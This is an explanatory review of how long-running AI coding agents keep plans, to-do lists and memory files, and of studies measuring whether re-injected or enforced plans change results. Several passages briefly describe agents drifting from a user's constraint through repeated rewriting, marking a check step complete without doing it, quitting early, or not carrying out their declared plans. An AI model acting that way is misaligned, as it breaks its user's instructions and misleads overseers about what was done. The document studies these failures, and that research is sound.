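# Plans, to-do lists and memory notes that AI agents write to stay on course over long tasks

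## What agents write down on long tasks, and why

Here, an AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. These agents now work for hours or days on jobs such as building or rewriting a large program, and along the way they write to-do lists, plans, progress reports and notes on what went wrong. They do this because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time and by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anything a later step depends on, including the goal, must be in the text the model receives at that step.

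### The loop and its limits

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, or harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message. Each new prompt begins with the previous one, so the prompt grows with every tool call and every user reply.

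The text that builds up during a long task eventually reaches the limit of the context window, the largest amount of text the model can handle in one call. Engineers measure this limit in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and the model's own output counts towards it. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which may be enough to fill the window.

A model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens in its context window rises, even before the window is full. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this "context rot". Anthropic gives two reasons for it. The model relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs the model has to track with limited capacity. Models have also seen fewer long texts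 than short ones in training. The decline is gradual, but Anthropic expects it to affect windows of every size for the foreseeable future.

That is a forecast from a vendor, and advice about harnesses goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so the engineers built context resets into the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not behave this way, and the resets were no longer needed. Some of the current reasons for keeping notes may also stop applying to newer models.

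However, a bigger window would not remove all of them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, separates three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task requires, how many tokens a model can attend to at once, and whether information persists in the system from one step or session to the next. These vary independently, so a system with an enormous window still has no long-term memory if every session starts with nothing saved from earlier ones.

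When a prompt nears the limit, the harness shortens it by summarising or deleting content, a process called compaction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness has the model summarise the message history. The summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and leaves out redundant tool outputs. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. A lighter method deletes only the raw results of old tool calls. Codex at first produced a prose summary. According to Bolin, it now gets back a list of items, including an encrypted one that stands in for the earlier conversation and that users cannot read.

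The model can no longer see what compaction removes unless the harness has stored it elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to know which tokens future turns will need. A detail that looks trivial when the harness cuts it can turn out to be essential later. This is why text is stored outside the window, in a file that the agent or the harness can bring back. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a system in which the model creates, edits and deletes files in a memory folder. Its standard prompt includes an instruction to assume that the window might be reset at any moment. For long jobs, Anthropic suggests using compaction to keep the prompt short and stored files to preserve information the model must not lose.

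Here, a session is one stretch of work that starts with a fresh context window. Other sources define it differently. *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word for the complete log of events, which can outlast any number of windows, and Chen and colleagues use it for a continuous period of interaction with an agent. In a job that takes six sessions, the agent loses everything not stored in a file, or otherwise loaded into the prompt, five times.

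### Four kinds of text

The texts that agents write differ in who writes them, how long they last and who reads them.

| Text | Writer | Lifetime | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | The model, as it reasons towards its next action | At most one session, and less if the harness compacts it | The model at later calls in the same session |
| Plan or to-do list | The agent, a person, or both | Until the task ends or the plan changes | The agent as it works; a person who approves or follows the work |
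| Progress file | The agent, at stopping points | The whole task, across sessions | The next session; a person checking on the work |
| Lasting memory note | The agent, or a separate process that summarises earlier sessions | Beyond the task, until someone deletes it | Later sessions, perhaps on other tasks |

A plan states the steps an agent intends to take, and a to-do list is a plan with a status for each item. Codex has a built-in tool for updating its plan, and Claude Code makes to-do lists. A memory note is any text the agent stores for use after the current context window or session ends, so a progress file is a short-lived memory note.

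One file often does several of these jobs. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* contains a template for a plan that doubles as a progress file. The template has timestamped checkboxes, a section for surprises and the evidence for them, and a log of decisions with reasons. A newcomer with only this file and the current code should be able to take over the work. OpenAI reports that a very similar template let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

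OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a longer run, in which a developer at the company gave Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, an empty repository and asked it to build a design tool. Codex ran for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines of code. It worked with four files: a specification that fixed the goal, a plan with milestones and checks, operating instructions, and a log of status and decisions. The developer credits these files with preventing drift. That may be right, but this was a single run, with no comparison run without the files. Codex also ran tests after each milestone and fixed what failed, which could account for much of the result.

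It is hard to tell who wrote the files in that run. The developer writes that he put the specification, plan, constraints and status into files himself, but the opening prompt told Codex to generate the milestone plan from the specification. Authorship matters because findings about instructions that a person wrote carefully may not hold for notes that an agent wrote in passing. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, people write the CLAUDE.md files and Claude writes "auto memory" from a user's corrections and preferences, though a command can also have Claude draft the first CLAUDE.md. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that a background process in Codex turns earlier conversations into memory files. OpenAI advises users not to make these files the only place they record a rule that must always apply.

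### A plan file for a 40-module program

Suppose that a user asks an agent to convert a billing program of 40 modules from Python 2 to Python 3, the older and newer versions of a programming language. The work will take six sessions. The user sets one constraint: "do not change the public interface". The public interface is the set of functions that other programs call, with their names, inputs and outputs; if the agent alters any of it, programs that it has never seen may stop working. The case is invented, but the layout of the file follows OpenAI's template in outline. At the end of the first session it reads:

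```
PLAN: convert the billing program to Python 3
Updated by the agent, end of session 1 of 6

GOAL
All 40 modules run under Python 3 and pass the existing tests.

CONSTRAINT (user's words)
Do not change the public interface.

PROGRESS
[x] Session 1: modules 1-6 (converted, their tests pass)
[ ] Session 2: modules 7-13
[ ] Session 3: modules 14-20
[ ] Session 4: modules 21-27
[ ] Session 5: modules 28-34
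[ ] Session 6: modules 35-40, then the full test suite

DECISIONS
- Keep get_total(customer, month) exactly as it is.
  Reason: other programs call it.

NOTES
- Module 6 returns dates as text. Module 19 probably
  relies on this. Not checked.
```

### What it takes for a note to carry intent

A file like this can be complete and accurate and still not affect the work. Four conditions have to hold for it to preserve the user's intention from the first session to the sixth.

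The agent must later read the plan or note it stored. Putting that text back into the model's input is called re-injection, and harnesses do it in different ways. Claude Code loads its memory at the start of every conversation. The prompt for Anthropic's memory tool includes an instruction to check the memory folder before doing anything else. Some Claude Code rules apply only to certain folders, and the harness loads them only when the agent opens a matching file. A constraint filed under the wrong folder could therefore stay out of the model's input for the whole job.

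The note also has to change what the agent does after reading it. In session 4, the agent must leave alone a function that it would otherwise have renamed. The file alone can't show whether the note made this difference, so runs with the note have to be compared with runs without it. A related measure, plan adherence, is the degree to which an agent's actions carry out the steps of its plan, but an agent that follows its plan closely might have done the same without one. Anthropic says that Claude treats both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as "context, not enforced configuration". A user who needs to rule out an action has to use a hook, which is code that the harness runs before the tool call regardless of what the model has chosen.

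Repeated rewriting can also change an instruction's meaning. By the last session, the agent may have rewritten the plan file five times, and the harness may have compacted the conversation even more often. "Do not change the public interface" could turn into "keep the interface stable" and later into "avoid unnecessary interface changes", a wording that permits what the user forbade. A series of small changes like these can lead to goal drift, in which an agent's actions come, over time, to serve a different goal from the one it was given. OpenAI's template partly guards against this by requiring each revision to remain fully self-contained and to define every technical term in plain language, so that no later reader has to guess at the meaning.

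Finally, the agent should revise the note only for a reason. In session 3, the agent may discover that module 19 has to come before module 16, and the plan should allow that change. The template therefore includes the rationale, date and author of every decision. A record of who or what wrote a note, when, and on what evidence is called the note's provenance. It lets the agent in session 5 tell a change that followed a discovery from a copying error. Only a new instruction from the user would justify changing the interface constraint.

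A note can meet all four conditions and still be false, in which case it does more damage than a false note the agent ignores. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of what agents store between tasks, describe how a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the system retrieves it more strongly. They propose asking of any stored item what permits it to influence an action, who may use it and for which tasks, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether its effects can be undone, and whether it counts as evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment. The last question is useful for the plan file, where the line about module 19 is a guess, and weak evidence at best, while the line about the interface is a commitment. In the next session, the agent reads both as plain text in the same file and can tell them apart only by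 the words "not checked" and the heading above the constraint.

### Intentions and text files

*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987), a philosophical account of commitment over time, treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise a person's activity over time and with other people. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday evening must work out how to get to the airport and has a reason to decline a dinner invitation for the same hour. The intention therefore gives the person further questions to settle and rules out some options. These two roles reflect two demands of rationality, that a plan include means to its ends and that its parts be consistent with one another. Intentions are also stable. People often leave settled questions closed out of habit, and because their time to think is limited, they would get little done if they kept reopening them.

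The plan file clearly resembles this. Its unchecked boxes are problems to solve in the next session, and its constraint should rule out any solution that renames a public function. Bratman and two colleagues also applied the theory to artificial agents. Their design screens out options incompatible with the current plan by default, but has a separate mechanism that lets exceptional ones through.

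A written plan is least like a human intention in its stability. A person who intends to fly on Sunday keeps that intention without rereading it, whereas a text file affects an agent only when the model reads it, and the model works out afresh each time what to do about it. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that this lack of stability means language-model agents are not normal agents. The underlying model stores no record of earlier exchanges, can give different outputs for the same input, and can react strongly to small changes in wording. They accept that adding the earlier text to the prompt makes an agent more consistent, but argue that persistence then depends on how someone selects, summarises or appends that text, and that an incomplete or altered history may lose or reverse a decision. Their argument is conceptual, so finding out how often this happens in working agents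 would require measurement.

Agents' notes may also fail to be consistent. On Bratman's account, a person who notices that two intentions conflict is under rational pressure to give one up. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick one arbitrarily when two instructions in its files contradict each other. A person has also usually formed the intentions they act on, whereas an agent starting a new session inherits a file that was written in an earlier one and that anyone with access to the folder could have edited since. Bratman's account is therefore more useful as a standard for agents' notes than as a description of them.

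For the billing program, whether they meet it in practice depends on three empirical questions. Do the six sessions produce a better conversion with the plan file than without it? If the guess about module 19 is wrong, does the agent catch the error in a later session, or does it build on the error until a dozen other modules depend on it? And can an overseer (a person or a second model that checks the agent's work and may correct or stop it) rely on the file to find out whether the public interface is still intact?

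## How a plan kept in view during a run affects results

The effect of a plan file is easier to study within a single session than across the six sessions of the billing conversion. In such a session, the agent writes a to-do list and the harness keeps showing it the list as it works. In 2026, researchers began comparing the same agent's results with and without such a list.

### How the plan gets into every input

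Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a small harness with parts they could switch on and off separately, and published its prompts. When planning is on, standing instructions require the model to call a tool named update_plan as its first action on any task of about three steps or more. On the first turn, the harness adds a reminder that no plan exists yet. The model then sends the tool a list of steps, each marked pending, in progress or completed. The harness stores the list and adds the current version to the model's input before every later turn, along with a reminder to keep it up to date.

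Halfway through the first session of the billing job, the re-injected list might look like this:

```
[completed]    Convert module 1 and run its tests
[completed]    Convert module 2 and run its tests
[in progress]  Convert module 3 and run its tests
[pending]      Convert modules 4-6 and run their tests
[pending]      Check that no public function has changed
```

The model changes the list by sending a complete new one, which replaces the old. Under the instructions, the model must keep exactly one step in progress at a time, mark each step completed as soon as it is done, and add new steps as it discovers them. The tool stores whatever it receives, so if the model marks the last step completed without comparing any functions, the harness will show that step as completed on every later turn.

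The harness adds the list again each time and does not keep these copies in the conversation history, so compaction cannot shorten or distort the current version. But the list exists only in the harness's working memory, so it disappears when the run ends, unlike the files that carry work into a later session.

### Why put it at the end?

The usual argument for re-injection is based on the plan's position in the input. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) found that language models used a relevant passage best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. A plan that an agent writes on its first turn moves towards the middle as tool outputs are added after it. Re-injection puts a fresh copy at the end.

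In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a July 2025 post from Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, Yichao Ji described how the agent creates a file called todo.md and rewrites it as the task progresses, checking off what it has finished. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, long enough for the agent to lose track of its objectives. Ji says the rewriting repeats those objectives at the end of the context, where the model gives them more attention. He was explaining a design that seemed to work, and the post reports no comparison with runs without the file and no measurement of the model's attention.

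An instruction in the user's request can also be well placed without a plan. The request is normally near the beginning of the input, and Liu and colleagues found that models use information better at the beginning and end than in the middle. Fan and colleagues' harness kept the task description at the beginning word for word, however much of the later history it compacted, so an instruction such as "do not change the public interface" would stay in a favourable position. A re-injected list mainly adds a record of which steps are done and which comes next.

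### What the repetition costs

A 300-token plan shown on 100 turns adds 30,000 input tokens to a run if each input contains only one injected copy. If the harness instead leaves every copy in the history without compaction, the second input contains two copies and the hundredth contains 100. The total is then 300 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100), or about 1.5 million tokens.

The model also has to write the list. Every call to update_plan contains the whole list, so ten updates of a 300-token plan require about 3,000 output tokens. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, between four and six times as much at the prices Fan and colleagues used. Repeating the plan is billed at the output price if the agent rewrites its own file, as Manus's does, and at the input price if the harness re-injects a stored list.

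Even so, the repetition adds little to the cost of a run. For Mistral-Medium-3.5, the most expensive model in the study, 30,000 input tokens cost 4.5 cents, while an average attempt at a coding problem with planning cost $3.14. A plan affects the cost much more by changing how many turns the agent takes.

### Coding agents with and without planning

Fan and colleagues tested four models with planning on and off, keeping the rest of the harness the same. Three were versions of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size). The fourth was Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. The agents worked on SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 real problem reports from Python projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Each agent had a context window of 128,000 tokens, a limit of 300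 steps and one attempt per task.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified: success, off → on | Cost per task, off → on | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success, off → on | Cost per task, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
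| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

The only statistically significant difference in success was on SWE-Bench Verified, where the smallest model solved 126 problems with planning and 68 without. On Terminal-Bench, the same model solved 12 tasks with planning and 8 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In five of the other six comparisons, the agents solved slightly fewer tasks with planning, and in the sixth they solved the same number.

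With planning, Mistral's costs fell by about a third on SWE-Bench Verified and 40% on Terminal-Bench. The largest Nemotron saved 30% on the first benchmark but only 4% on the second. Fan and colleagues conclude that planning helps weaker models succeed and mainly saves money for stronger ones. Their table supports this, but the evidence that planning helps weaker models comes from only one weak model. Nemotron-3 120B, which ranks between the weak and strong models, gained no accuracy and spent more on one benchmark and less on the other.

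To find out what changed, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, label the purpose of each turn, such as finding the relevant code, editing it or checking the result. Human annotators who labelled a sample of 200 runs agreed with about 94% of GPT-5.5's labels.

The smallest model often stopped too early. Without planning, its median run on SWE-Bench Verified lasted five turns, and 69% of its runs ended before it had edited any code. With planning, the median was 40 turns, and 28% of runs ended without an edit. The cost of the longer runs rose faster than the success rate. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives roughly 36 cents per solved problem with planning and 15 cents without.

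The two strongest models nearly always made an edit, with or without a plan, and then kept checking their work. Planning cut the median run from 108 turns to 74 for the largest Nemotron and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly by reducing the checks after an edit. Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant, and for the benchmark's tests most of them probably were, since success changed so little. In the billing program, though, an extra check could find a renamed function that the existing tests miss, if those tests don't cover every function that outside programs call.

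The list may explain both patterns by showing whether any steps remain. Unfinished steps could prompt a model that tends to stop early to continue, and a completed list could prompt a model that tends to over-check to stop. The study did not test this explanation directly, and it doesn't fit the middle model, Nemotron-3 120B, well. On SWE-Bench Verified, the share of that model's runs that ended without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4% when planning was on.

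### Notes the harness does not show again

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, found much smaller effects from two other tools for writing things down. They tested coding agents using three models (Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and six sets of tools on 65 software problems, running each combination ten times, for a total of 11,700 runs. The baseline agent had only a command line. One variant added a scratchpad for free-form thoughts, and another added a hypothesis tracker, where the agent could record a suspected cause of the bug with a confidence level and later mark it as validated or invalidated. The other three variants changed how the agent searched, edited or ran code.

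The proportion of problems solved was similar for all six sets of tools. Xu and colleagues expected this because they had designed the tools to give the agent roughly the same abilities, so they also measured how reliably an agent could repeat a success. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that k attempts at the same problem all succeed. If c of n attempts succeeded, it is calculated by dividing the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Occasional failures lower the score sharply. An agent that solves a problem in eight of ten attempts gets 56/252, or 0.22, for k = 5.

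The scratchpad lowered the average score for five attempts from 0.046 to 0.029 for Qwen, from 0.290 to 0.268 for Kimi and from 0.296 to 0.279 for Claude. The hypothesis tracker lowered it slightly for Qwen and Kimi but raised it to 0.315 for Claude. Simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files more than doubled Qwen's score, to 0.106.

Writing notes may have made so little difference because many scratchpad entries closely resembled the reasoning that the same model produced without a scratchpad. The comparison measured overlap in wording, which could partly reflect shared file names and error messages. In most runs with the hypothesis tracker, the agent either never used it or recorded only one hypothesis, so the agent was not weighing alternatives. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple tools like these, which neither retrieve information nor require the agent to reason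 differently.

The two tools also differed in what they returned. After each entry, the scratchpad returned only a confirmation and some counts, such as the length of the text. The entry stayed in the history where the agent had written it and was not repeated later. The hypothesis tracker returned the full list of hypotheses so far, but only when the agent called it, which happened fewer than five times in most runs.

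### Why the two studies do not settle the matter

Fan and colleagues had the harness re-inject the plan text during the run and saw large effects, while Xu and colleagues mostly did not re-inject it and saw small ones. The studies also differed in several other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that re-injection made the difference.

When Fan and colleagues switched planning off, they removed the planning instructions, the first-turn reminder, the tool and the repeated display of the plan all at once, and they say their results measure the combined effect. The smallest model might have improved just as much if the harness had made it divide the task into steps but never shown it the list again. The scratchpad also differed from the plan in more than the lack of repeated display. It held free-form reasoning with no steps to mark as completed, and the agent did not have to write a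 plan before starting work.

The models also differed in how often they quit early. Nemotron-3 30B often quit after a few turns, and planning kept it going. Qwen3Coder-30B, which has about the same number of parameters, averaged more than 60 steps with only a command line. It rarely quit early, so a plan could not help it much in that way.

Re-injection might also matter most in conditions that neither study tested. Fan and colleagues compared planning on and off only with the largest of their four context windows, 128,000 tokens. An agent with a 32,000-token window loses more of its history to compaction, so a protected copy of the plan could help it more. Even with planning off, their harness could produce something like a plan, because it prompted the model to include the goal, the pending work and the next step when summarising old history.

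A direct test would give every agent the same planning instructions and tool, and vary only whether the harness shows the plan again. Another group could see the user's original request repeated instead, to separate the effect of the plan from that of any reminder. Experiments with periodic plan reminders come closer to this design, though they focus on whether agents follow their plans.

### Storing a plan and enforcing it

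*Bridging Thought and Action* (Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these parts by comparing four versions of an agent that controlled a simulated mobile robot. The first was not asked for an explicit plan. The second wrote a plan that the system did not store, so the agent might have to produce it again later. In the third, the system stored the plan in a scratchpad and added the result of every action there. In the fourth, the system stored the plan and let the agent use only the tool that the plan named for each step, unless the agent explicitly made a new plan.

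In the longest task, the robot had to follow a person, memorise a landmark and, after some unrelated conversation, lead the person back to it. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Model | No plan | Plan not stored | Stored plan | Stored plan that restricts tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
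| Kimi-K2 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| All four, out of 80 | 35 | 43 | 45 | 54 |

Storing the plan made almost no difference on this task, with 45 successes compared with 43 without it. It helped more on the simplest task, answering a question about the building's rules, where successes rose from 59 to 68 out of 80. One would expect the opposite if a stored plan mainly keeps an agent on course through a long job.

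Restricting the agent to its plan raised successes on the long task from 45 to 54, and the two GPT-OSS models accounted for eight of the nine extra successes. Successes rose from 68 to 71 on the simple question and from 63 to 68 on a task of intermediate difficulty, finding a room from a description of its purpose. These differences are weak evidence because each model had only 20 trials per task. Even the combined difference on the long task is only about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Mahmud and colleagues describe the results as indicative trends and do not claim statistical significance. Some of their published percentages disagree with the counts beside them, so the counts are safer to use.

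If the effect is real, it comes from the harness enforcing the plan, not from the model paying more attention to it. This makes the agent depend more on the plan being right. In a separate trial on a physical robot, the restricted agent succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts, compared with 23 for the original system without the planning step. The researchers recorded an incorrect or invented plan in ten attempts, the same number that failed. On the billing job, an agent that discovers module 19 has to come before module 16 could not change the order until it recognised that its plan was wrong and replaced it.

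### Making the plan stand out by removing other text

A harness can also make a plan more prominent by shortening the text around it. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *HiAgent* with GPT-4 Turbo on five kinds of simulated task, including rearranging blocks, changing a tyre and mixing drinks. The agent wrote a subgoal before it acted. Once the agent judged the subgoal complete, the system replaced the detailed record of that stage with a summary, so the agent saw its earlier subgoals with their results and full detail only for the current one.

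Average success across the five tasks rose from 21% to 42%, and the model's input was 35% shorter on average. On the tyre-changing task, the ordinary agent succeeded 10% of the time. Writing subgoals while keeping the full history raised this to 40%, and also hiding the details of completed subgoals raised it to 60%. This is some evidence that dividing the work into steps helps by itself and that removing old detail adds to the benefit. However, the success rates on this task are all multiples of ten, which suggests that there were few test problems, and GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model.

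The agent could retrieve the hidden details. Without that option, success on the tyre task fell from 60% to 50%, though average progress was slightly higher. Fan and colleagues gave their coding agents a similar way to recover old tool outputs, but the agents hardly ever used it. They averaged about one retrieval per two tasks with the smallest window and less than one per hundred tasks with the largest. The harness in that study showed the model the current plan on every turn, but the model saw old outputs again only if it retrieved them.

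## Whether agents follow the plans they write

A plan can stay in the model's input on every turn, and even improve the results, without the agent carrying it out. The list for the first session of the billing conversion tells the agent to convert and test modules 1 to 6 and then check that no public function has changed. Whether the agent completed every step, whether it kept to the order, and whether it acted as it did because of the list are separate questions. An agent that checks the functions before changing anything has completed that step, but too early to detect any changes. If the agent does everything in order, it might still have worked the same way without the list, out of habits it acquired in training.

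Researchers can check whether an agent carried out the steps in its plan, and in what order, by comparing the plan with a log of the agent's actions. To find out whether the plan caused those actions, they have to edit or remove the plan and see whether the actions change.

### Plans that agents declared themselves

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task and then work on the task in an ordinary agent loop. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), Mind2Web and WebArena (both tasks on websites), and SWE-Bench Verified.

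The model also chose one of four forms for its plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, while a sequential plan is a list that the agent may revise after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals with smaller steps under them, and a search plan lists alternative routes to the goal. The plan was then added to the model's input, but the harness did not force the agent to follow it.

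A program compared each plan with the actions that followed. It counted the agent as keeping to the plan's structure only if it could match every checkable step to an action in the planned order, though other actions could come in between. In one household task, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It visited two countertops before picking up a mug, a detour the program allows, and then did the rest in order.

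The table gives the percentage of runs that kept their structure, as a range across the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
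| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

Oota and colleagues write in their summary that 22–45% of runs on the first three benchmarks kept the declared structure, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-Bench Verified. Agents did better on WebArena, but it is unclear by how much because the paper's text and table differ. The rate is 66–69% in the text, with plans averaging fewer than four steps, while the table has the figures above, with averages of five to seven steps.

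Agents follow longer plans less often partly because a plan counts as followed only if every step is carried out in its place. An agent that does this for each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, will follow a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld fit this pattern. It followed 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of plans with six or seven, and both figures imply about 80% per step. Gemma's fall from 50% to 5% is too steep for the scoring alone to explain. It implies a drop from about 86% per step to 63%, so Gemma either followed longer plans less faithfully or wrote them for harder tasks.

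People also find it hard to say whether a run followed its plan. Two annotators judged the same 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa with each annotator was about the same, at 0.31 and 0.34. The low percentages in the table are good evidence that agents often depart from their plans, but the exact values depend on matching rules that reasonable people would apply differently.

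### When the harness enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built a separate harness for each form of plan, so that the form determined how the agent proceeded. The predefined harness works through the list without changing it. The sequential harness revises the remaining steps after each result. In the hierarchical harness, a coordinator splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. The search harness has the model write up to four plans and tries each one in a fresh copy of the environment. A judge model, which is not told which attempts succeeded, then picks the best.

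DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 48% of the ALFWorld tasks when its plan was given only as text, and on 92% with the best of these harnesses. The gain on SWE-Bench Verified was smaller, from 36% to 44%.

| Condition (DeepSeek-V4) | ALFWorld | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Plan given only as text | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Predefined, enforced | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Sequential, enforced | 0.63 | 0.40 |
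| Hierarchical, enforced | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Search, enforced | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Form chosen by the model, enforced | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The two headline gains come from whichever form turned out best on each benchmark. When the harness enforced the form the model had chosen, success rates were 0.72 and 0.42. The models' choices did no better than assigning the same mix of forms to tasks at random.

The 0.92 score on ALFWorld is also weak evidence that keeping to a plan helps, because the search harness tried three or four plans per task and kept one result. Extra attempts explain part of the gain. When the same judge picked the best of three runs without a plan, the score was 0.53, and at least one of the three runs succeeded on 0.60 of the tasks. The remaining advantage presumably comes from trying different plans. An agent can only do this where it can restart from a clean copy, as it can with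 a folder of code but not after sending an email.

The predefined harness, which comes closest to holding an agent to a single list, raised DeepSeek's score by 0.08 on ALFWorld and 0.01 on SWE-Bench Verified. Gemma gained far more, going from 0.15 to 0.52 on ALFWorld and from 0.13 to 0.25 on SWE-Bench Verified. Mahmud and colleagues saw a similar split when they restricted a simulated robot agent to its planned tools, with two of the four models accounting for most of the improvement.

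Even an enforced plan often goes unfinished because the agent reaches its step limit. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged almost 14 steps, of which the agent completed two. It finished the whole plan on 0.5% of problems but solved 44% of all problems, the best result of any plan form, so the hierarchical harness did not need every planned step completed to be useful.

### A compliance score for plans that people wrote

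Many coding agents work from a plan that a person wrote into their standing instructions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of one such agent, SWE-agent, mostly on SWE-Bench Verified. The runs used four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard plan for fixing a bug has four phases: finding and reading the relevant files (navigation), writing a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), editing the code (patching), and testing the edit (validation).

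The researchers compared eight settings:

- the standard plan
- no plan
- the standard plan without reproduction
- the standard plan without validation
- the standard plan with the project's existing tests run at the start and end
- the standard plan with a summary of the changes at the end
- the standard plan with patching moved before reproduction
- the standard plan repeated to the agent every five steps

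They scored each run with a formula that combines three fractions:

```
compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run at least once. Order is the size of the largest set of phases whose first appearances follow the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases that appear in the plan, the run or both, so it falls when the agent enters a phase the plan does not include.

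In one run that did not fix the bug, the agent started reproduction at step 1, navigation at step 5, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. In the planned order (navigation, reproduction, patching, validation), the starting steps are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence has three members (1, 8, 10), so order is 3/4. With fidelity of 1, compliance is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

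Another run went straight from reading files to patching and then stopped. Its coverage is 2/4, and its order is also 2/4 because only two phases can be in sequence, so its score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63. Skipping a phase therefore lowers the score more than misplacing one. The score also counts only each phase's first appearance, so an agent that goes through each phase once in order and then wanders between them still gets full marks for order.

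Broad phases are much easier to label than individual steps. Two annotators and the labelling program agreed almost perfectly on 320 actions (0.99 on a scale like Cohen's kappa), compared with 0.35 between the annotators of the household runs. But because the phases are broad, the score cannot show whether the agent patched the right file.

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small followed the phases in order almost every time, but it also ran existing tests that the plan did not mention, which lowered its fidelity. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. The two DeepSeek models often omitted phases or changed their order. Compliance was significantly higher in successful runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini's unsuccessful runs were slightly more compliant, as one would expect if it relies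 on the plan mainly when a problem is hard.

Removing the plan showed that a plan can change an agent's work considerably even when the agent follows it badly. The DeepSeek models had followed the plan less closely than Devstral-small, but without it they mostly read files, wrote a patch and stopped, and DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell sharply. Devstral-small still worked through most of the standard phases without the plan and solved only slightly fewer problems, so much of its high compliance must have come from training.

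### Reminders and incomplete plans

Repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models solve more problems. Both groups had the same plan from the beginning, so this tests repetition more directly than the experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which switching planning off also removed the plan. But the researchers did not test a reminder with other content, such as the original bug report.

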